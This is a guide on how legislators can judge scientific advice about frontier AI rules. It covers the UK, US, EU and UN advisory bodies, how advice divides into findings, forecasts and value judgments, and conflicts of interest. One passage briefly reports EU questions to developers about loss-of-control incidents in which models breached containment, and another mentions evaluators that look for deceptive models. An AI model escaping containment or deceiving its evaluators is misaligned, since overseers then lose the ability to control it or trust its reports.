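# How to evaluate the advice that scientific advisers give governments on frontier AI rules

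## Who advises governments on frontier AI and what their advice contains

Governments that write rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, rely on technical advice from outside the legislature. This advice comes from expert panels, public bodies that test models, and private organisations that no government appointed. An adviser is any person or body that gives a government or legislature technical advice on AI, with or without an official appointment. A developer is a company that builds and trains frontier models. An evaluator tests models, or a developer's safety practices, and reports what it finds. Many evaluators are also advisers, because legislators often have only their reports to rely on.

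### Why legislators need advisers

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares AI with car safety, where US government researchers put dummies in cars, run the cars into walls and share the data with the public. Legislators have no equivalent routine to rely on for AI. Developers hold the models, most of the data on what the models can do, and much of the expertise needed to interpret it. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that nobody systematically collects or publishes information on what current systems can do and what effects they have, and that companies guard much of it for competitive reasons.

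Governments have usually relied on the peer-reviewed literature for other scientific questions. Pouget and colleagues argue that this works less well for frontier AI. Researchers publish much of the important work outside peer review because the field moves so fast, and legal worries or competition can influence what companies choose to share.

Money and staff alone do not solve the problem of access. In November 2026 New York State launched a testing programme with more than 80 scientists and the computing power of a $500 million public-private partnership. But the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget pointed out in *New York will independently test AI models*. From January 2027 a state law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, though it will not give the state's researchers access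 to unreleased models.

### The advisers in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body whose mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are. Its staff design and run their own tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological misuse, and they run some of these before a system's release in cooperation with its developer. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, and says the science is too new to certify that a system is safe.

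The American counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing.

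MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the tasks that the Commerce Department gave the centre in 2025. They include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of biological, chemical and cyber risks, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The same office therefore measures risks and argues against some of the rules that its measurements might support. The Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, and reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

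The European Union's Scientific Panel is the expert panel closest to enforcement. It advises the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026, in their personal capacity. The Brussels Times reports that the panel has 60 members serving two-year terms, and that its subjects include systemic risks, evaluation methods and the classification of models. A separate Advisory Forum, with members from industry and civil society, deals with standards and other implementation problems. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. Although the office has statutory powers, it started by asking the companies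 about every instance in which a model had breached containment and what each company had changed afterwards.

The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed its 40 members to the General Assembly in early 2026, after an open call drew more than 2,600 applications. He told the press that the members serve in their personal capacity and that their job is to assess the real impacts of AI across economies and societies. He expected a first report in time for a meeting of governments in July. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists employees of Google DeepMind and Meta, which both develop AI.

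The International AI Safety Report is older and narrower. The UK government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work. Pouget and colleagues report that representatives of 30 nations could comment and dissent on the first edition, but Bengio, as chair, had full editorial control. The writers used only published sources, so the report could not include information that developers had kept private. Bengio now also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so agreement between the two bodies is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent ones.

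In the United States, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the President, but not Congress, on all of science policy, including AI. Under a 2025 order, it has at most 24 members, who serve without pay, and the President chooses those from outside the federal government (Federal Register, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2025). The White House announced the first appointments only in March 2026 (*President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). The co-chairs are the venture capitalist David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, according to Scientific American (2026).

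Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that a new task force agreed on 15 October to commission a PCAST report on AI risk, with biosecurity and dual-use applications as one of its three areas. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to finish its own 120 days of work, but PCAST's founding order expires on 23 January unless the President extends it.

No public authority appoints private evaluators or gives them a mandate. METR, in California, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, in London, looks for deceptive behaviour in models. These organisations depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and the Associated Press noted that the large developers can limit that access or dispense with the evaluations altogether. Private and public evaluation also overlap. In October 2026, Scale AI released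 DualChem, a chemistry test it had built with CAISSI for government evaluations.

### The four parts of a piece of advice

Advice tends to reach a legislator as one sentence saying that the government should do something because of some danger. That sentence can contain four different kinds of claim. To illustrate them with an invented example, suppose an adviser urges a legislature to require independent tests for biological misuse before a developer releases a frontier model. The last column of the table gives the adviser's reasons, also invented, for this "testing recommendation".

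| Part | Kind of claim | In the testing recommendation (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | What someone has observed or measured | Current models give novices some uplift in biological tasks relevant to weapons |
| Forecast | What will happen, ideally with a probability and a date | That uplift will grow within two years |
| Value judgment | Which outcomes or errors are worse, and by how much | A missed danger is far worse than a needless test |
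| Recommendation | What a government should do | The law should require independent tests before release |

A recommendation always depends on findings, forecasts and a value judgment, even when the adviser doesn't state the value judgment. Any one of the three can be wrong even if the other two are right.

The finding depends on the meaning of "uplift", the increase in what people can do with an AI system over what they can do without it. Sources differ on what "without it" means. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes uplift as the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. The AI Security Institute compares AI systems with existing tools such as internet search, which is a harder standard to beat. In another invented example, 20 of 100 novices complete a planning exercise from their own knowledge, 35 complete it with a search engine,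 and 40 complete it with a search engine and an AI model. The model's uplift is 20 points over unaided novices, but only 5 over novices who can search. An adviser could truthfully write "some uplift" in both cases, so a legislator would want to know which comparison the adviser used.

Evaluators cannot responsibly ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use harmless stand-in tasks, and the AI Security Institute warns that they must then show that the stand-ins are appropriate. Many tests involve no novices. DualChem, for example, consists of 600 chemistry questions, which Scale put to roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop reported that the models were generally about 50% accurate and that the best performers reached about 67%. Those figures measure how well models answer the questions, not whether a novice could use the answers. The institute's staff say that nobody should draw strong claims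 from automated tests alone, and they use such tests to guide slower studies with human participants.

The US government has also not yet settled on a method for evaluating uplift. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI was asking for public comment on a draft on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The forecast could be wrong even if the finding is sound. Models may learn more biology over two years while developers' safeguards improve faster, or novices may turn out to be held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill, which text does little to teach. Equally, a study that finds no uplift today doesn't rule out a large uplift in two years. The hypothetical adviser's forecast also gives no probability and no measure of growth, so after two years the adviser could point to almost any increase and claim to have been right.

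The value judgment differs from the finding and the forecast because no experiment could settle it. Two advisers can accept the same finding and forecast and still give opposite advice. Suppose one holds that missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as testing a harmless one, and the other holds that it is 3 times as bad. If they simply compare the expected harm of each choice, and assume that the test would catch the danger, the first should favour testing once the chance of danger passes 1 in 100, while the second should wait until it passes 1 in 4. They will therefore disagree about testing if both think the chance is about 1 in 20.

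A value judgment can still go wrong. The adviser may have overlooked a harm, such as the delay to a model that would have helped medical researchers, or may hold a view of the stakes that the legislature and its voters do not share. Part of the comparison can be estimated. At the AI Security Institute, light automated testing takes one to two weeks from start to report, while the most thorough tier, which can include studies with human participants, may take several weeks. A needless test therefore takes up some weeks and the work of scarce specialists. It is still a value judgment to decide how many needless tests are worth running to avert one disaster.

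Finally, an adviser can describe the danger accurately and still recommend the wrong measure. The AI Security Institute points out that users can bring out new capabilities after release, for instance by training a model further or connecting it to software tools. A single test before release would miss these capabilities. The legislature might also lack evaluators with enough access to do the testing, or might get more safety for the same money by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

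Few advisers supply all four parts. Testing bodies mostly produce findings. Pouget and colleagues think an international scientific assessment should ideally be "policy-relevant" but "policy-neutral", meaning it should address policymakers' questions without prescribing what to do. PCAST exists to advise on policy, so it routinely makes recommendations. A legislator may therefore receive a recommendation from Washington that is based on a finding from London and an unstated value judgment.

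### What the usual criteria test

People mostly judge scientific advice by the adviser's independence from developers, how the adviser handles value judgments, results, or procedure. Much of their disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the advice.

An adviser's independence matters most for the finding, because that is the part a legislator is least able to check. Someone chose the tasks, the baseline and which results to report. A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias an adviser's judgment, whether or not it does. It is a reason to examine the finding more closely, but it cannot show that the finding is false, and an adviser with no ties can still run a bad study. Ties can also bias the other parts of the advice, above all the weight an adviser gives to the cost of testing.

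A legislator who asks how the adviser handled values is checking the value judgment and how it affects the recommendation. For the testing recommendation, the legislator would ask whether the adviser said how much worse a missed danger would be, and whether a different answer would change the advice.

Results are most useful for judging the forecast, because in two years an evaluator can repeat the uplift study on newer models and compare the result with the forecast. They are much less useful for judging the recommendation, because the legislature will see only what followed from the choice it made. A review of procedure looks at how the adviser reached the advice, such as whether the evaluators fixed the baseline before seeing the data or whether outsiders had a chance to object. It can expose carelessness in any of the four parts, but careful people following good rules still produce some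 false findings.

Advice is good if the evidence available at the time supported it, if the legislature could accept its value judgment on reflection, and if the proposed measure suited the danger. Whether the government took the advice and whether things went well afterwards are separate questions. Legislatures adopt bad advice that is convenient and reject good advice that is expensive. If this legislature adopts the testing duty and five years pass without a biological attack involving AI, the tests may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. The tests could also catch a dangerous model in their first year even though the finding behind the law was unsound. For example, the adviser's original study might have compared novices who had a model with novices who had nothing, not even a search engine, and reported the difference as if it were uplift over search.

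## Whether advisers may have ties to AI developers

The EU's AI Act reserves seats on its Scientific Panel for experts who are independent of every AI provider. The United Nations' panel includes employees of Google DeepMind and Meta, and PCAST, which advises the US President, includes Meta's chief executive. The bodies differ because people disagree about how to handle conflicts of interest. Some would exclude any expert who has one, while others would admit such experts but require them to disclose their ties and recuse themselves from decisions in which they have an interest.

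Both sides can accept that a tie to an AI developer does not prove bias, and that a biased adviser may still be right. But a legislator usually can't tell whether a tie has affected the advice, so a government needs a rule that works without that knowledge.

### The case for exclusion

David Michaels, the longest-serving head of the US workplace safety agency, wrote about industry's attacks on the science of health hazards in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008). He holds that institutions have to eliminate conflicts of interest because nobody can manage them. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, quoted him in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter asking the European Commission to keep conflicted experts off the EU's panel. The group wrote the letter 21 months before the Commission appointed the panel's members.

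A defender of Michaels's position can argue that even an honest adviser may not notice a bias towards an employer. With disclosure, readers learn that a tie exists but must work out for themselves how far to discount the advice. Recusal keeps the adviser out of a vote, but by then the same person may have helped to choose the questions, the reading and the other experts.

ICCL added reasons specific to the EU panel, whose members may examine developers' documents and whose advice feeds into enforcement. A developer that dislikes a decision can go to court and argue that the panel was not impartial. ICCL cited a March 2024 judgment in which a drug company, D&A Pharma, won a challenge of this kind. This is the letter's best argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone being biased. A court could annul the Commission's decision over an expert's conflict of interest even if the expert had been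 right about the model.

The letter is less convincing on the supply of experts. ICCL argued that developers have spent years funding academics and think tanks, so the Commission could not manage the resulting conflicts of interest. But it also expected the Commission to find enough impartial experts easily, since public money supports many of Europe's best academics. These claims are hard to reconcile. ICCL itself quoted Jonathan Kanter, then a senior US antitrust official, on how rare truly neutral academic experts have become. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them.

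An exclusion rule that counted every tie to an AI developer would disqualify most of the field. A workable rule has to ignore some ties, such as a small grant that ended ten years ago, and deciding which ones to ignore is already a way of managing conflicts of interest.

### The case for admitting some experts with ties

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative before the UN panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) propose a mixed arrangement. They think that people in industry know more than anyone else about AI's capabilities and risks, and may share more of what they know if a panel consults them regularly.

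For the invented testing recommendation, someone who spent last year running biological tests inside a developer would know which safeguards users get around, which dangers the tests miss and how long a thorough test takes. An academic might have only the developer's published summary. Former employees know some of this too, but the field changes so fast that their knowledge is soon out of date.

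Morse and colleagues would still keep industry out of the central positions. Their expert committee of 15 to 20 people would exclude anyone who currently works for a government or company, or receives significant consulting fees from one. Under it, four working groups would each have 15 to 20 experts, at most three of them with industry ties. Committee members would chair these groups, vote on the groups' reports and write the panel's annual report. A separate industry council would comment on drafts, and could add footnotes to the annual report if all the council's members agreed.

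The plan's definition of a disqualifying tie covers employment and consulting income and expressly allows former employees, but it does not mention shares. A researcher who left a developer last month and kept a large shareholding might therefore qualify for the committee.

In practice the two camps are closer than Michaels's principle suggests. Both want the people who write the main conclusions to have no current ties to developers, and both give industry a place elsewhere. ICCL suggested that if the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts, it could turn to those with conflicts through the EU's Advisory Forum. The camps still disagree about whether a developer's employee should help with drafting or only give evidence. Other people can question evidence given on the record, but an insider who reads a draft may notice a mistake that nobody would have thought to ask a witness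 about.

Whether advisers may have ties to AI developers depends partly on which part of the advice they contribute to. Experts with ties are most useful for the finding. They have no special authority on the value judgment, because working at a developer does not teach anyone how much worse a missed danger is than an unnecessary test. Since legislators can seldom check a finding themselves, a panel that uses such experts should get their conclusions along with data and methods that someone without ties can re-examine.

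### What each kind of tie could bias

Different kinds of ties to AI developers work quite differently. The table lists the main kinds and which way each might push an adviser on a question like the testing recommendation.

| Tie | What it could bias most | Possible direction |
|---|---|---|
| Current pay from a developer | Which results the adviser reports, and how heavily the cost of testing counts | Towards rules that suit the employer, usually lighter ones |
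| Shares in a developer | Forecasts, and how heavily delay counts | Towards high hopes for the technology and low estimates of its danger |
| Past employment | Whose claims the adviser believes | Lighter rules out of loyalty, stricter ones out of grievance |
| Expected employment | Willingness to recommend what developers oppose | Lighter rules |
| Research grants | Which questions the adviser studies | Towards the funder's concerns, whether those are costs or dangers |
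| A funder that holds a developer's shares | What the adviser leaves out | Towards rules that suit that developer, which may be strict |
| Ideological commitment | The forecast and the value judgment | Lighter or stricter, depending on the commitment |

Ties to industry can lead advisers to support stricter rules as well as weaker ones. A large developer that already has a testing department may welcome a legal testing requirement that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. An evaluator that recommends compulsory independent tests may later sell them. Researchers whose grants depend on AI being dangerous have a reason to find danger, while a grant from a developer gives researchers a reason not to look for it.

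An adviser who has left an AI developer may still own shares in it, and those shares rise in value when investors believe that its next model will be far more capable. The adviser might therefore accept or even exaggerate the forecast that uplift will grow within two years, while insisting that the company's own safeguards are enough.

Expected employment is the hardest tie to disclose, because an adviser who hopes to join a developer next year has no contract to declare and may have told nobody. A government can impose a waiting period between the advisory post and the job, but this also discourages some good candidates from advising.

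A panel can't sensibly use recusal to deal with ideological commitment, because the commitment covers the whole subject. An adviser who thinks that AI may end human life, or that regulation will give China the lead, would have to withdraw from everything. A strong opinion may also be a conclusion the adviser reached after years of studying the evidence, rather than a prejudice. The panel can instead appoint people who disagree with one another.

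Financial ties and strong views often occur together. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes a complaint OpenAI made to NBC News about a story on its legal threats against nonprofit critics. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had paid the reporter through a fellowship. One of Tarbell's funders is the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks and which the story mentioned. NBC added a disclosure. Tarbell's director replied that funders have no influence over what fellows write, and said it was telling that OpenAI had not addressed the facts. Readers had good reason to want to know about the funding, but it had no bearing on whether OpenAI had sent the threats.

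Tani also recalled a 2023 Politico report that the Horizon Institute for Public Service had funded fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to Anthropic, had "effectively created" the institute. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, says that AI has enormous potential and could also pose unprecedented risks. A fellow who wanted to please such a funder might favour stricter rules in general or whichever rules suited Anthropic, which could differ. The report of the funding does not show that any fellow did either.

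### The interests of PCAST's members

FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel* lists the council's first 13 appointees. According to R&D World (2026), all 13 have a financial stake in AI.

The connection is direct for eleven of them. Seven lead or have led large technology companies: two at Oracle and one each at Nvidia, AMD, Dell, Meta and Google. Nvidia earned nearly 90% of its $216 billion in annual revenue from data centres and AI, and Oracle has an infrastructure partnership with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years. Marc Andreessen's investment firm holds shares in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI, and Fred Ehrsam co-founded a fund that invests in crypto and AI. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run energy companies that stand to gain from data centres' demand for electricity. R&D World reports weaker links for the other two. David Friedberg's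 firm invests in agricultural technology and biotechnology, and John Martinis, a Nobel laureate in physics, co-founded a quantum computing company.

Competition between several of these companies would not make the council balanced on the testing recommendation. Its members may disagree about which company should bear a cost, but most of them share an interest in keeping the total cost low. Meta and Google would have to submit models for testing. Nvidia and AMD would not, but they would sell fewer chips if testing slowed the industry down, and the energy companies would sell less power.

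Recusal also fails when every adviser has the same conflict. If all 13 withdrew from decisions that affect AI companies, none would be left to write about AI. The White House said in March that it would appoint more members, and it could assign the work to new members who don't have that conflict.

The question matters for the report on AI risks that President Trump's task force wants from PCAST. The council appears not to have published it by late November 2026. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* cites a Wall Street Journal report that David Sacks, the council's co-chair, is also an outside participant in the task force. If so, he would be involved in both the body that requests the advice and the body that gives it.

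If the report favours voluntary measures, readers will find it hard to say why. The members' stakes could explain it, and so could the administration's own position. Officials told the Journal that the task force would leave the management of risks mainly to industry, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* relays a White House account that the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. The report might also favour voluntary measures because they are the better policy.

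If this council instead recommended compulsory testing before release, its advice would be more credible because it would go against the apparent interest of several members. A legislator should still check whether the testing requirement would favour the largest companies.

### The UN and EU panels

The UN chose a more permissive rule than Morse and colleagues had proposed, since current employees of developers sit on the main panel, not only in working groups. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) nevertheless describes the panel's work as an independent scientific assessment.

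Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that readers have to take the panel's independence on trust. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't say how much they gave or on what conditions. It also published no declarations of members' interests. The critics add that none of this is evidence of capture.

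According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), UN officials did assess members' declarations of interests before nominating anyone, and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where they thought them necessary. This is compatible with the critics' complaint, because even if the UN checked every member carefully, the public can't see what it found or who agreed to withdraw from what. Someone reading a passage on how developers test their models would want to know whether the Google DeepMind employee helped write it.

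Other scientific bodies handle conflicts of interest in different ways. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The critics want the UN panel to publish full declarations and to set up a standing committee and recusal rules, because they think disclosure alone is not enough.

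They also suspect a bias unrelated to pay. They think the panel gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they object that the panel never explained how it ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the ranking reflects considered judgment or just who was on the panel.

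The critics disclosed ties of their own. Virginia Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the critics' laboratory receives EU grants. They argue, among other things, that the panel should have built on existing instruments such as the EU's AI Act. A reader could take the EU grants into account and still decide that they are right.

Excluding advisers with ties to developers would not remove developers' influence on the panel's evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and groups close to them.

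The EU wrote a stricter rule into law. The AI Act, as quoted by ICCL, requires "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". This covers far more than frontier developers, because many small companies also provide AI systems. It doesn't specify whether past employment or an old research grant counts, and it doesn't cover money from governments and foundations, or strong convictions. The same article requires the Commission to "actively manage" conflicts, so the EU has in effect adopted both approaches, excluding advisers with ties to providers and managing any other conflicts.

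### Ties that authors did not disclose

Both disclosure and exclusion depend on somebody knowing about the tie. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) argues that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they commit to far-reaching rules. Casper and colleagues counted five authors, out of seventeen, with company affiliations that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale or :probabl.

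A note added to the article in October 2024 stated that several authors had "unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation" and were giving only their personal views. As Casper and colleagues object, the note still named neither the people nor the companies. Readers therefore could not judge from it whether those ties mattered.

The count shows a failure to disclose ties, but not that the companies shaped the argument. Twelve other authors who are not in the count signed the same text, and a demand for strong evidence can be sincere even if it would also spare an author's company some regulation. Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive that they do not demonstrate. They also argue against setting the standard of evidence too high, so the omission helps their case.

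### Recusal in the Clifford case

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, spends public money on high-risk science. Its founding chair, Matt Clifford, had advised the Prime Minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to remain ARIA's chair.

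The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later told Parliament that officials learned of the plan on 31 July and assessed whether they could sufficiently reduce the actual or perceived conflict of interest. He said they agreed in August that Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not let the company profit from what he learned at ARIA. Clifford announced the new job on 2 September.

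Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she noted that much of the research ARIA pays for involves AI, and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford decided on 6 September to step down, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work.

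The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) cites the news site Sifted as reporting that ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, so its chair would have worked for one of its suppliers. Sifted also reported Anthropic's response that Clifford had taken no part in the licence discussions and had no sight of them. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

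Clifford was to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and McDonald listed the conditions for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford had to withdraw from any decision that might influence the wider AI sector in a way that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. The research agency therefore lost the chance to work with a leading developer because of its chair's other job.

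McDonald expressed confidence in the safeguards and asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process. He did not answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious to be resolved by recusal. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee had also asked the government to publish its assessment, in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). McDonald's letter to Onwurah describes the assessment but does not reproduce it.

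The case provides little evidence on whether recusal prevents bias, because Clifford decided to leave four days after the arrangement became public. It does show that officials can approve an arrangement that legislators then refuse to trust. It also suggests a limit to recusal. A chair can easily stay out of one contract, but staying out of everything that affects a company whose product is useful in most sciences is much harder and would leave the chair with little work.

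### Yoshua Bengio's several roles

An adviser can also have overlapping interests without working for a developer. Besides his work on the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU panel and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute, according to Kahl. In July 2025 he joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund at the UK's AI Security Institute.

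Two organisations that Bengio founded have received or been promised British public money. In April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, a research institute in Quebec whose staff were to help write the safety report. Its first stated reason was Mila's unique relationship with Bengio as the report's chair. The Alignment Project later awarded LawZero, a nonprofit, up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project that Bengio leads. That is about 2.6% of the £27 million the fund had by February 2026. The grant goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally.

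Members of the House of Lords asked about both the contract and the grant. According to Kahl, a minister replied that the law required the government only to confirm that it had assessed conflicts of interest in the contract, which it had done. The minister did not say whether the government would publish even a summary. On the grant, the government answered that the advisory board has no role in choosing projects, which is an important safeguard. But the peer had also asked what interests the board's members had declared and what recusal rules applied, and the government did not answer those questions.

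Kahl notes that advisers could still influence a fund by shaping its priorities before anyone applies. The Alignment Project published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so the board could have shaped that call only if officials had consulted its members beforehand. The government has not said whether officials did. Kahl raises these as questions for the institutions and does not accuse Bengio of anything.

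Leading publicly funded safety research could bias an adviser, though probably not towards lighter rules. The adviser might overrate the dangers that the research addresses, or hesitate to criticise the government that pays for it. A rule that covered only ties to developers would not address either possibility.

Kahl thinks the weakness is in how institutions divide the work. The official who checks a contract looks only at that contract, and the people who award a grant look only at the applications. Each can follow the rules while nobody considers how one person's roles affect each other. He asks each institution to consider an adviser's other roles when they are relevant to the job it is giving, but he does not want a global supervisor of experts. A legislature can do the same by asking every adviser for a single list of current posts, grants and shareholdings, including any money from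 governments.

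## Whether advisers should withhold their values or declare them

Even an adviser with no posts, grants or shares to declare has to judge how bad a missed danger would be compared with an unnecessary rule. Some philosophers and scientists think advisers should keep this judgment out of their advice and supply facts and options for elected officials to weigh. Others reply that advisers can't leave such judgments out, because they already make them in producing the facts, and so should state them openly.

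The dispute is much older than frontier AI. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Most people would want far stronger evidence before approving the drug. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

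### How the weights decide the recommendation

Advisers who agree on the facts can still disagree about the testing recommendation, and simple arithmetic gives the probability of danger at which each should start to favour it. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a needless rule, and L the loss from having no rule when the danger is real, minus what the rule would have cost.

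With the rule, the legislature wastes C if there is no danger, so the expected loss is (1 − p)C. Without it, the legislature suffers L if the danger is real, so the expected loss is pL. An adviser who wants the smaller expected loss should recommend the rule when

pL > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, and therefore

p > C/(C + L).

The right-hand side is the adviser's threshold. Suppose two advisers, Ana and Ben, have read the same studies and both put the probability of danger at 5%. Ana thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless rule (L = 99C), so her threshold is 1% and she recommends testing. Ben thinks it is 4 times as bad (L = 4C), so his threshold is 20% and he advises against testing.

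The formula assumes that the tests would always catch the danger. If they caught only half of the dangerous models, the rule would prevent half the harm but cause the same delay, and the thresholds would rise to 2% for Ana and 40% for Ben. The formula also puts deaths and delays on a single scale. People who refuse to do this would still have to say how likely a disaster must be before they would want the tests, and any answer implies a rough weighting of deaths against delays.

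### The case for leaving the weighing to legislators

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, answered Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because their job is to say how probable each one is. His example was a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more confidence that the batch is safe than a vet deciding about a monkey, so no single verdict would suit them both, but both can use the same probability. On this view, Ana and Ben should each report only the 5%, and the legislature should apply its own weights.

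Jeffrey's answer is attractive mainly because it is democratic. Voters can remove a legislator who weighs safety against delay badly, but they can't remove Ana. Jeffrey's answer also lets advisers who disagree about policy sign the same report.

Jeffrey's answer is one defence of the value-free ideal, which holds that ethical and political values may guide which questions scientists study but not how they evaluate the evidence. Cologna and colleagues (2022), in *The Communication of Value Judgements and its Effects*, connect this ideal with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which wants its scientists to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They also cite interviews in which most of the panel's scientists felt a moral responsibility to be more than neutral advisers but also believed their credibility depended on neutrality.

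An adviser who follows the ideal can still say something about policy. Cologna and colleagues use a distinction that the philosopher Carl Hempel drew in 1965 between instrumental value judgments, that a measure is good for reaching a given goal, and categorical ones, that the goal itself is good. Scientists can test the first kind, but no test can confirm the second. Ana could tell the legislature that independent tests would be effective if its goal were to keep the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack below some figure. But legislatures rarely name such a figure, so the adviser often has to guess the goal.

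Gregor Betz, a German philosopher, defended the value-free ideal in 2013 by recommending that scientists hedge their claims. If the evidence doesn't settle whether uplift is 4 points or 12, they should report that range. They can keep weakening a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, and then they no longer need to ask how bad an error would be. Betz thinks this standard is realistic because scientists treat many claims as certain enough for any practical purpose.

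The American political scientist Roger Pielke was more concerned with how scientists behave once they enter a policy debate. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) he described four roles they can take. The table applies them to the testing recommendation.

| Role | What the adviser would do |
|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publish a study of uplift and take no part in the debate |
| Science arbiter | Answer the legislature's factual questions, such as how much a model helps novices who can already use a search engine |
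| Issue advocate | Argue for compulsory tests, or against them |
| Honest broker of policy alternatives | Set out compulsory tests, voluntary agreements, DNA screening and inaction, with the likely effects of each |

Pielke accepted open advocacy as a normal part of democracy but warned against "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists argue for a policy while claiming to report only what the science shows. Ben would be doing this if he told a committee that the science does not support compulsory tests. The 5% probability comes from the science, but his opposition to the tests also depends on his own weights. A committee member who shared Ana's weights would conclude that the evidence was against testing.

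An honest broker also has some power over the outcome, because the legislature will probably choose from the options the broker lists. If the broker leaves out DNA screening, few members may think of it. Pielke thought that groups of experts with different views could do this job better than one person.

### Value judgments inside the finding

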